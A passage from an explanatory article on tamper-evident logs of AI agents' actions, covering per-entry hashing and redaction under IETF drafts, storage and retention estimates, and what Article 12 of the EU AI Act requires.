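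Deleting part of a record is more complicated if one signature covers the whole session. A related individual draft at the IETF would store agents' sessions in a format called vCon, which has rules for redaction and for the legal basis for keeping data. Slides for an IETF meeting describe removing one reasoning entry that contains personal data while keeping the rest of the record. Hashing each entry separately would allow this, because the deleted entry's digest could stay in place. But an operator could also delete an embarrassing entry and claim that it contained personal data. The remaining digest would show that an entry was missing but not what it had contained.

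In Jamshidi and colleagues' tests, the log grew almost in proportion to the number of requests, so for a given number of requests, its size depends mainly on how much each entry stores. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and the full record of each takes up 10 kilobytes. Six months of full records would take up about 1.8 terabytes, while their SHA-256 digests would take up less than 6 gigabytes.

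The company would have to keep the full records for as long as the law or its customers require. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months, which meets the most common requirement they found. Records from some US government systems must be readily available for 12 months and then kept in cheaper storage for another 18 months.

### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Both drafts cite Article 12 of the EU's AI Act as a reason to keep such records. The article requires that high-risk AI systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)", so that people can identify risks and trace how the system worked. It applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that books business trips.

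Kamimura gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the duty becomes enforceable, which is the date the Act set for most high-risk systems when the EU adopted it in 2024. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for most of these systems until as late as December 2027, so a company should check the Act's current text rather than rely on the date in the draft.

Kamimura also lists tamper-evident storage among Article 12's requirements, but Article 12 doesn't mention it. Birkholz and colleagues list rules that require protection against tampering, including payment-card and US government standards but no provision of the AI Act. They also place the six-month minimum retention period in Article 19, whereas Kamimura attributes it to Article 12.

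An ordinary log that the company could edit might therefore satisfy Article 12 itself. But if a regulator later suspected the company of changing its log, a root held by someone else would be much better evidence than the company's word.
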